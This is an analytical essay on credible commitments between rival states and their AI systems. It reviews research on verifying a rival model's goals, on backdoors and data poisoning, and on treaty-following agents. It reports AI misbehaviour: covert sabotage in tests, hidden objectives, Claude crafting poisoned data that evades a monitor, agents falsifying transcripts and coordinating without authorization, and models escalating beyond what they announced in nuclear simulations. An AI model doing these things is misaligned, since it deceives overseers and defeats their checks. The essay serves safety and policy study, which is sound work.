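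The main difficulty is getting the agents to choose the same demands as before. If A's agent took the lottery into account, it would refuse any offer below 0.6, although it would have accepted 0.55 to avoid a war. Each government must therefore be able to check that the other's agent still bargains as though a clash meant war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other, where this check should be easiest.

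### Other ways for an AI system to bind itself

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and no one yet knows whether their goals can be read. AI systems that could not exchange readable code might try other mechanisms, but each has a practical weakness.

| Mechanism | Why a rival might believe the promise | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign for transparency | The new system is simple enough to inspect | The old system may have arranged a way to cheat before the redesign |
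| Separate modules | The rival can inspect the part that handles the deal | Other parts may influence or bypass it |
| A much more capable verifier | It can assess intentions that the parties cannot | It is expensive, and may have to keep growing as they do |
| Chains of trust | A third system that both sides trust vouches for each | The right links may not exist |
| Automatic devices | A simple trigger leaves little room for a change of mind | They suit only simple commitments, and can misfire |
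| Delegates with different incentives | The delegate has its own reasons to keep the promise | It may be as hard to read as the system that sent it |
| Reputation | Cheating would cost the system future deals | It fails when one victory could end all future dealings |
| Valuing honesty for its own sake | The system doesn't want to cheat | The rival still has to verify that it has this value |

Several of these methods require the other side to spend effort on checking, so they may work better for promises than for threats. A party that wants a deal has a reason to examine the evidence, whereas the target of a threat may do better to ignore it. The exception is a machine that retaliates automatically, which can make a threat credible without the target's help but is too crude to carry out a complicated trade.

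### Experiments with visible strategies

Researchers have begun testing whether language models can use this kind of transparency. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code.

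Agents based on the model Kimi-K2 then wrote programs that received their opponent's code. Each of ten runs had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Between stages, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

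The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest ones were exploited only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, but in the coin game the plain payoff maximizers took over.

These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium, because the programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and doesn't require reading any code.

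*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) removes the repetition and replaces code with plain English. In each pairing, one player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' written strategies and decides which choice that player's strategy requires. Glass entered nine strategies and paired each with every other and with itself. The winner, which shared only with strategies that would share with it, scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. When Glass repeated them with other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78.

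The ranking depends on which strategies Glass entered, and the judge helped cooperation considerably. When two strategies both amount to "share if the other would share with me", mutual sharing and mutual taking are equally consistent, and the judge chose sharing. It also carried out every strategy as written, so nobody could announce one policy and follow another.

Even so, the strategies that finished second and third took from each other. One punished players who were generous to exploiters, and the other punished anyone who took from the unconditionally generous. Their conflict is a small version of the war Kokotajlo describes between AGIs that disagree about what counts as bullying.

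Learning to cooperate may be harder than recognizing a cooperative strategy. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace each player's program with a number. A player's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, to some degree, on its opponent's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number to raise its own payoff.

With the payoffs in the table above, and both players starting at even odds of cooperating, a small increase in a player's own chance of cooperating lowers its payoff by a third as much as an equal increase in its opponent's raises it. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if each player responds to the other's number more than a third as strongly as to its own. When Todorov and colleagues had the system learn this responsiveness from zero, it did not reliably succeed. Selfish training may therefore fail to produce conditional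 cooperation even in systems capable of it.

Many language models cooperate without seeing any code, which also complicates experiments with them. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that language models cooperate at high rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and barely respond to changes in incentives. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56.1 percent with fixed partners to 28.5 percent with changing ones, while a Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions.

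How much agents cooperate also depends on the game and the model. In the baseline test of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where agents decided how many tokens to contribute to a group, Claude cooperated every time and a Qwen model never did. The Qwen model also broke 13.3 percent of the 143 explicit promises it made across the experiments. High cooperation in a game with visible code is therefore little evidence that the visibility caused it, unless the same models also play the same game without visible code.

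Duclaux and colleagues also cite an August 2026 report by the evaluator METR, which found that many agents in one evaluation had coordinated without authorization. But those agents shared a goal, so the episode does not show that rivals with different goals would cooperate.

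## Verifying the goals of a rival's AI

The strategies in these experiments were short enough to read. A government deciding whether to trust a rival's AI faces a neural network instead. It must find out four things, each harder to establish than the last: how many AI chips the rival has, what those chips are running, how the rival trained a given model, and what that model will try to do.

### Counting chips and checking their work

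Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty between the United States and China that relies on this fact. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. The main secrets a country would give up are the size and location of its data centres, which an enemy could use to plan attacks on them.

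A stricter limit is harder to police because it requires a more complete count. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips, running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, could perform that many in about seven weeks, and a hundred chips are easy to hide. If the limit were a hundred times higher, a cheater would need 10,000 chips to reach it in the same time.

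Inspectors need some access to the data centres to learn what the chips are running. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first establish whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones. One method is to log all the work, rerun a random sample of it on trusted chips and compare the results. If 5 percent of the log entries were false, and rerunning a false entry always exposed it, the chance that a sample of 100 caught none of them would be less than 1 percent.

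Rerunning the work exposes the model, its users' requests and the developer's methods, so the trusted chips would have to be kept at a sealed site. Cryptography may eventually offer a more private check by proving that a particular model produced an output while keeping the model secret. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on such "provable inference". As far as is publicly known, no rival states operate a comparable system. The nearest thing is a voluntary effort by one developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates its computing power and describes its plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

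### Reconstructing a training run

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check how a developer trained a model. The developer keeps the training data, the code and a series of snapshots of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A verifier picks some of the intervals between snapshots at random, repeats the training for each, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones. They can't match exactly, because chips introduce small differences. The verifier must also confirm that the last snapshot is the model in use.

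This reveals far more secrets than counting chips, because the record holds nearly everything a competitor would need to build the same model. Even a complete record may not explain the model's behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind investigated why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. Some of their examples came from a "teacher" model, whose answers another model learned to imitate. The second model picked up a confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Dropping certain small sets of prompts left both habits in place, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts removed them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data passed on the habits.

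### Why a complete copy of a model doesn't reveal its goals

A model's weights are stored in a file. Two governments can each compute a short fingerprint of the file to confirm that they have the same one, and either can run the model and look at every number. This would be enough to verify FairBot, because the rule it follows is written in its code. But a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, which are unlabeled and were not written by a programmer. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with any certainty how such a system would act in situations unlike its training.

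An inspector cannot test a model on every possible input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Behaviour also depends on things outside the model file, such as the instructions, tools and stored notes that the operator supplies.

Inspectors can test a model in realistic scenarios, but it may act differently if it recognizes a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional research project in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs, the model remarked that the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the project in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, which gives little sign that the suspicion affected its behavior. But Lynch and colleagues could not rule out suspicions that the model never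 stated.

A treaty inspector would worry about a model that behaves well because it has recognized the inspection. The most important situation to test, when the model's own government could win outright by breaking the deal, is also the hardest to stage.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran an experiment that resembled this kind of verification. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting supposed flaws in the automated grader that scores answers during training. One supposed flaw was that the grader gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send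 the model prompts, did not.

This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the auditors. They knew something was wrong with the model, the hidden objective affected ordinary conversations, and the training data contained documents describing it. A government hiding a loyalty in its own model would try to avoid giving auditors any of these advantages.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. None of the models admits to its behaviour when asked. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only required talking to them, especially those that used other AI models to write varied prompts. Success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour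 and how hard they had trained the model not to confess, and in a real inspection the side with something to hide would control both.

Audits also find biases that nobody planted. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes one in Anthropic's model, Claude. Claude gave lower odds that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI instead. A rival that found a bias like this in a treaty partner's model would have trouble telling whether it was deliberate.

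### Backdoors and poisoned data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find, given standard assumptions in cryptography. Their first result applies when inspectors can run a model but not look inside it. For any model, a malicious developer can make a second version that responds to a secret trigger, and no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the two versions differ. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce.

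The paper's second result shows that a developer can hide a backdoor even from inspectors who have the weights and the training data, though it applies only to certain simple networks. The developer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and hides the backdoor in the random numbers that the method uses. Nobody has proved the same for large language models, but the result suggests that a state checking a rival's training should insist on helping to choose the random numbers.

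Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study in which researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic planted malicious instructions in 0.1 percent of a model's early training text. The backdoor survived later training on entirely clean data and never appeared in response to ordinary requests. When the trigger was present, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts. If every prompt was equally vulnerable, that corresponds to about 8 percent per attempt, which would still worry anyone relying on the model to keep a treaty. Larger models were more vulnerable, although the largest was small by current standards.

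Screening training data can miss examples that would make a model misaligned. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and Anthropic has other defences besides monitoring data, but a state trying to cheat would also be able to practise against a monitor.

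Data that is harmless in one training set may do harm in another. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on poisoned data that had almost no effect by itself but produced a backdoor when mixed with clean data. In one experiment, a model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, about the same as before training. When poisoned examples made up a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 16 percent under the triggering instruction but didn't change under ordinary instructions.

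Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned examples cannot learn whether the bad behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger, because the task and the trigger always appear together. The clean examples show the task without the trigger, so the model links the behaviour to the trigger. If this holds for larger models, two inspectors who each approved half of a dataset could not safely conclude that the whole was harmless.

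### What interpretability tools can support

Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is doing from its internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why fully explaining neural networks is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's team. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

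Translating internal activity into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put a pattern of activity into words and another to rebuild the pattern from those words. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model had apparently recognized a test without saying so. It also helped AI agents find the problem in a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to the training data. But training rewards the two models for accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

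Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They can give an investigator good leads and sometimes catch a problem as it happens, but they cannot certify that a model has no hidden goal, which is what a suspicious rival would want to know.

The alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

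### What outside evaluators see and what a rival would demand

In late 2026 the leading American companies began letting outsiders examine their AI more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Six METR staff work at the company, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

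OpenAI gives outside groups narrower access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

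OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models can act against users. However, Apollo secured the right to explain such limits publicly.

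Evaluators may lack access even after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the main model involved (Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). They worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

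A hostile state would demand much more than any of these groups received. It would want to choose its own inspectors, bring its own tools, test every model including secret ones, and come back after each update. It would also want to show the evidence to its leaders without the other side's approval.

A country would have good reasons to refuse inspection. An inspector who took a copy of the weights would have the model, and one who learned which inputs make it fail would also know how to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton give a similar example, in which inspectors discover an army's weak point.

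Even full access would not be enough for a rival state to verify a model's goals. Anthropic aims to have evaluators understand its systems as well as the company does, but the company is itself uncertain about its model's goals, so a rival state with the same understanding would be uncertain too.

### How much confidence a deal requires

Verification may not have to be perfect. Suppose a deal is worth 0.6 to a government if the rival honours it and 0 if the rival betrays it, while having no deal is worth 0.5. If the government thinks the rival will honour the deal with probability q, signing is worth 0.6q, so it should sign only if q is above 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. If having no deal is worth only 0.3, perhaps because the government's leaders now believe a race could end with humans losing control of AI, the threshold falls to 0.5.

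Both sides have to be confident enough in each other to accept a deal. In the territorial dispute from the start, the fallbacks were 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. With a 60–40 split, A needs a confidence of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 in B, and B needs 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 in A. They could adjust the split to make up for a difference in trust, but if both had a confidence below 0.8, the sum of the two fallbacks, no split would satisfy both. A more destructive war would lower that sum, so rivals with more to lose from fighting need less trust.

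An audit can provide some of this confidence. Suppose a government thinks a rival's model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and its audit catches three-quarters of dishonest models and never flags an honest one. Out of 100 models, 50 honest ones and 12.5 dishonest ones would pass on average, so the government can be 80 percent confident that a model that passes is honest. That is enough if the government's fallback is 0.3, but slightly too little if it is 0.5.

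If the rival had learned to hide things from the audit, so that the audit caught only a quarter of dishonest models, a pass would justify only 57 percent confidence that the model was honest. A second, independent audit that also caught three-quarters of dishonest models would raise the 80 percent to 94, but an audit that missed the same models as the first would add nothing. Nobody knows the detection rate against a determined state, and the rates researchers have measured on models they built themselves are probably too high.

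The consequences of betrayal matter as well. This table shows the confidence a government needs when an honoured deal is worth 0.6.

| Value of a betrayed deal | Fallback of 0.5 | Fallback of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (it notices in time to save something) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 (betrayal is far worse than losing the dispute) | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The claim that imperfect verification is enough therefore seems right for some deals. It is strongest when having no deal would be terrible and a cheated party could still recover. A limit on chips is one example, because either side could respond if the other broke it. The claim is much weaker when a government would hand permanent power to a model, because betrayal would leave the government with little or nothing.

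### Verifying the verifier

The best auditor of a very capable AI may be another AI, which would also need auditing. *AuditBench* uses a language model as its investigator. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it might conceivably inherit a hidden loyalty.

Each side could build its own auditor instead of agreeing on a shared one, and would then have to trust only its own work. But the inspected side would worry that the other's auditor was also being used to spy. It could insist on reading the auditor's code first, and on running the auditor in a sealed facility that releases only a pass or a fail. But the code would show the inspected side what the auditor looks for, and that side could then practise against the auditor, as Claude did against Anthropic's monitor.

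A check can also stop working without anyone intending to cheat. *The Story So Far* gives the example of a detector that recognizes a concept in a model's internal activity. If developers penalize the model in training whenever the detector fires, but the concept helps the model score well, the model may learn to store the concept in a form the detector misses. An honest government that trained its AI to pass a rival's audit might accidentally ruin the audit.

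The inspected side could hand over a fingerprint of its finished model before seeing the auditor's code. Any retraining would change the fingerprint, so that side could not retrain the model to pass the audit without being detected. It could still train its next model to pass the same audit, so the auditors would have to keep inventing new methods.

The chain has to end in something that people can check directly, such as the walls of the sealed facility or a short program that compares fingerprints. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team lists research on using language models to make formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) practical at a much larger scale. This might secure all the ordinary software that an inspection depends on, but it would not by itself secure the AI auditor, because nobody knows how to write "has no hidden loyalties" as a specification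 for a set of weights.

### Checking behaviour or construction instead

The parties might avoid having to verify an AI system's goals by agreeing on things they can observe. A treaty could limit the number of chips, or require the system to send certain orders through a channel that both governments monitor. An unauthorized order would be a breach whatever the system's reasons for sending it. But a system that is waiting until it can win will comply until then, so observing its behaviour works best when no single breach can be decisive.

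The two sides could also supervise construction together by agreeing on the code and data, jointly generating the random numbers, watching the training and taking a fingerprint of the result. This would stop either side from secretly swapping in a different model, and would block the route in Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem. It would not guarantee good behaviour, since agreed data can have unexpected effects and one side might still sabotage a jointly trained system. But a flaw that neither side knows about endangers both and gives neither an advantage, so rivals might accept that risk more readily than the risk of a secret loyalty planted by one side.

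Rival powers may not need a neural network for narrow tasks. A program that shuts down a data centre when a sensor reports a missile launch can be short enough for engineers from both countries to read every line, although they would still have to trust the sensor.

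## States that bind themselves by delegating to AI agents

A program that shuts down a data centre when a sensor reports a missile launch takes that decision away from the government that installed it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s that a party can gain by handing a decision to an agent that will carry out a threat, or keep a promise, when the party no longer wants to.

Suppose A and B settle a territorial dispute by giving A 0.6 of the land and B 0.4. If B then seizes another 0.05, A still has 0.55, which is more than the 0.5 it expects from a war, so A won't fight. B can predict this, so it takes the land. But suppose A has already handed the decision to a commander who will fight over any breach. Seizing the land would then start a war, from which B expects only 0.3. B gets 0.4 by keeping the agreement, so it does, and the commander never has to fight.

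This works only if B knows about the commander before deciding what to do. A must also be unable to easily take the decision back from the commander, or B will expect A to do so. Finally, B must understand what the commander counts as a breach, or B might start a war by accident.

A human commander can have second thoughts about carrying out a nuclear threat. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated nuclear launch systems could make such threats more credible because a computer doesn't take the consequences of nuclear war into account unless somebody programs it to. They consider these systems extremely dangerous and don't recommend them.

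In one study, British members of parliament and two samples of the public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO against helping. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. Automating the launch sometimes made an explicit threat even more credible, but the evidence was inconsistent across the three samples. Among the public, automated threats also increased support for military spending compared with vague threats, so a government that used an automated threat to protect a deal might provoke an arms race.

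### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The closest historical example is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built so it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

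In this version, a person still made the final decision. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a version without that human decision ever existed. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), the missile designer Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger and that his superiors had approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it and it "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several other interviewees said the military did deploy the automatic trigger, to be activated only in a crisis. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic" and says it entered service in 1985.

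Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret. According to a *Wired* article quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), even the lead Soviet arms negotiator then was never told about it. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, publicly described the system only after the Cold War. *The Independent* reported that other specialists found his account unlikely but not impossible.

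Perimeter failed as a commitment to a rival because the Americans had never heard of it, so it could not deter them. But it may have had another purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the *Wired* article's account, based partly on Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, that the Soviets built it "to deter themselves". Leaders who knew that their forces could strike back after an attack had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter could serve that purpose in secret, since only the Soviet leadership had to know about it.

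### Agents that retaliate and agents that restrain their own side

Forethought suggests that AI could improve on Dead Hand. Each country could give authority to AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, but in proportion to the offence. If one country slightly exceeded an agreed limit on computing power, for example, the other's agents might expand their own side's computing power by a similar amount.

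The fewer breaches the agents detect, the larger the response has to be to deter cheating. If B gains 0.05 by cheating, any penalty above 0.05 deters it when A's agents always notice, but the penalty has to exceed 0.10 if they notice only half the time. Poor monitoring therefore pushes governments towards harsher and more dangerous responses.

A country could also use AI agents to hold itself to a deal. Forethought describes AI systems that would damage their own side if it cheated, enough to make cheating unprofitable. A milder version would refuse to do what the deal forbids.

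A retaliating agent is useless against a rival strong enough to disable it, so it offers little protection once one side has gained a decisive strategic advantage. An agent that restrains its own side could still work then, because it operates inside the stronger country. But that country also physically controls the agent and has the most to gain from tampering with it.

### Why obedient agents can weaken a promise

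Governments and companies keep agreements through the people who work for them. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, argued that AI agents willing to break the law would make it harder to agree, before advanced AI arrives, on what will happen afterward.

In his toy case, two leading AI companies, X and Y, consider sharing their future profits if both adopt basic safety measures instead of racing. X worries that Y will build an agent whose goal is to maximize the value of Y's shares. That agent could secretly create another agent to earn money and send cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would have trouble claiming its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. X foresees these risks and refuses the deal.

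O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only law-following AI for their advanced agents and instruct those agents to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check the agents and how the companies developed them. Neither company could use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had equal access to it. O'Keefe thinks this arrangement would probably not be watertight but would give both sides much more assurance.

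*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, extends the idea to states. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press, and they may fear prosecution or foreign sanctions. An AI agent that cared only about serving its government would lack these restraints. It might even break a treaty without orders if it judged that its government would benefit. Other countries couldn't easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach and might assume that the government had. Even an honest government would then struggle to prove that it meant to keep its word.

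### How treaty-following AI would work

A treaty-following agent generally obeys its government but refuses actions that would violate a particular treaty. The article focuses on agents that governments use for work such as logistics, intelligence and military planning, and leaves private companies' agents for later. It concentrates on new treaties written for this purpose, though the method might work for existing ones.

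The agent itself would interpret the treaty before acting. In one possible design, which relies on the step-by-step written reasoning of current AI models, it would:

1. look for anything in its goal or plan that the treaty might forbid;
2. find the relevant provision and consider its plausible meanings;
3. if the text is unclear, consult other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty designates;
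4. estimate how likely the action is to be a breach, and compare this with the level of legal risk that the treaty or the designated body allows;
5. refuse if the risk is too high, and possibly suggest another way to reach the goal.

Suppose a treaty limits the size of AI training runs, and an official orders an agent to schedule one above the limit. The agent would refuse, whatever the official's rank, and might propose a smaller run. The parties could use the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for rules on interpreting the treaty, or write their own. The article also argues that an agent's actions should legally count as those of the state that deployed it, which would make it harder for a government to disown them.

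Full legal research before every action would take a lot of effort, so agents could use rules of thumb in ordinary cases, reuse reasoning from similar cases, or ask an agent that specializes in law.

AI models already do some of this work fairly well. In a 2025 international law competition, judges who didn't know that AI had written some of the submissions gave those submissions average to superior marks, although they found the legal analysis weaker than the organization. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying customary international law but, when pressed, turned out to have relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profits. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how it will interpret a treaty.

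The article presents treaty-following AI as a way for states to rely on less intrusive inspection. This seems plausible if both sides already trust the agents, but to establish that trust, the rivals would first have to check the agents' goals, which is difficult.

### Unbound agents, new governments and loopholes

A government could show inspectors the agents that follow a treaty and keep others that would obey any order. The article suggests binding all the agents a state deploys, so that officials can't send a forbidden order through a different department. It suggests the rule could even cover all agents operating from the state's territory. However, its analysis mostly assumes that fewer agents are bound. Even the widest rule would leave human soldiers and programmers free to do the forbidden work.

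A rival would therefore still need to know how many AI chips the country had and what they were running. As governments came to depend on AI, the promise would become more valuable because they would have fewer people able to do the same work without it, but hidden agents would also become more valuable.

The article suggests that treaty-following AI could make some promises "nearly irrevocable", such as a pledge to share the benefits of AI with other countries. But voters may later elect a government that opposes the treaty. If the AI agents let that government replace them, an election can undo the promise. If they resist, the country has AI systems that its elected leaders cannot control, which many people would consider worse than a broken treaty.

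A withdrawal clause offers a compromise. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. Treaty-following agents could keep to the terms during a similar notice period, even if their government wanted to break them sooner, and then accept new instructions. The rival would have that long to prepare, which would be enough only if neither country could gain a decisive lead faster than the other could respond. A longer notice period protects the rival better but binds more voters who never agreed to the deal.

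An agent that follows a treaty's text exactly will also carry out a plan that defeats the treaty's purpose without breaking its terms. O'Keefe's proposal therefore includes a rule that any ambiguity counts in favour of more restrictions on the agents and their owners. This rule would close some loopholes, but it would also lead agents to refuse some legitimate orders, perhaps including orders to defend the country.

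A limit on legal risk can create a loophole. Suppose agents may take any action with less than a 10 percent chance of being a breach. A government could divide a plan into 50 steps, each with a 5 percent chance of being a breach. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 92 percent, yet the agents would approve every step. The agents could close this loophole by judging the plan as a whole, but not if officials gave each step to a different agent and hid the overall plan from them.

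### Accidents that look like breaches

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it was a computer error and didn't pass the warning on. A system that retaliates automatically might have no equivalent of Petrov. If a monitoring system had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 years would be about 7 percent. With two such systems, one on each side, it would be about 14 percent.

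Proportionate responses would make a single mistake less disastrous, but the other side's agents might respond in turn. Suppose each side answers any injury with one 80 percent as large. A mistaken injury of 1 unit leads to responses of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the total damage approaches 5 units. If each response is 110 percent as large as the injury it answers, the responses keep growing until somebody stops them.

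Gentler responses are safer but may not deter. If B seizes land worth 0.05 and loses only 0.04 in return, it still gains. Agents could instead wait for an explanation before responding, as long as the other side couldn't win during the delay.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival states in 21 games of a simulated nuclear crisis. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Sometimes the simulation created an accident by replacing the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

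Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war. The models didn't always try to clear up the misunderstanding after an accident. In some games, a model reasoned that its accident had made it look reckless and tried to take advantage of that.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended scenarios, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of conflict it went further than announced 60 to 70 percent of the time. A rival that had tested either model only in calm conditions would have badly misjudged how it behaved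 under pressure.

Payne's results don't show that AI agents would start nuclear wars. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so they punished concessions. Payne ran only 21 games and can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios. None of the models he tested had a treaty to follow, and newer models have since replaced them.

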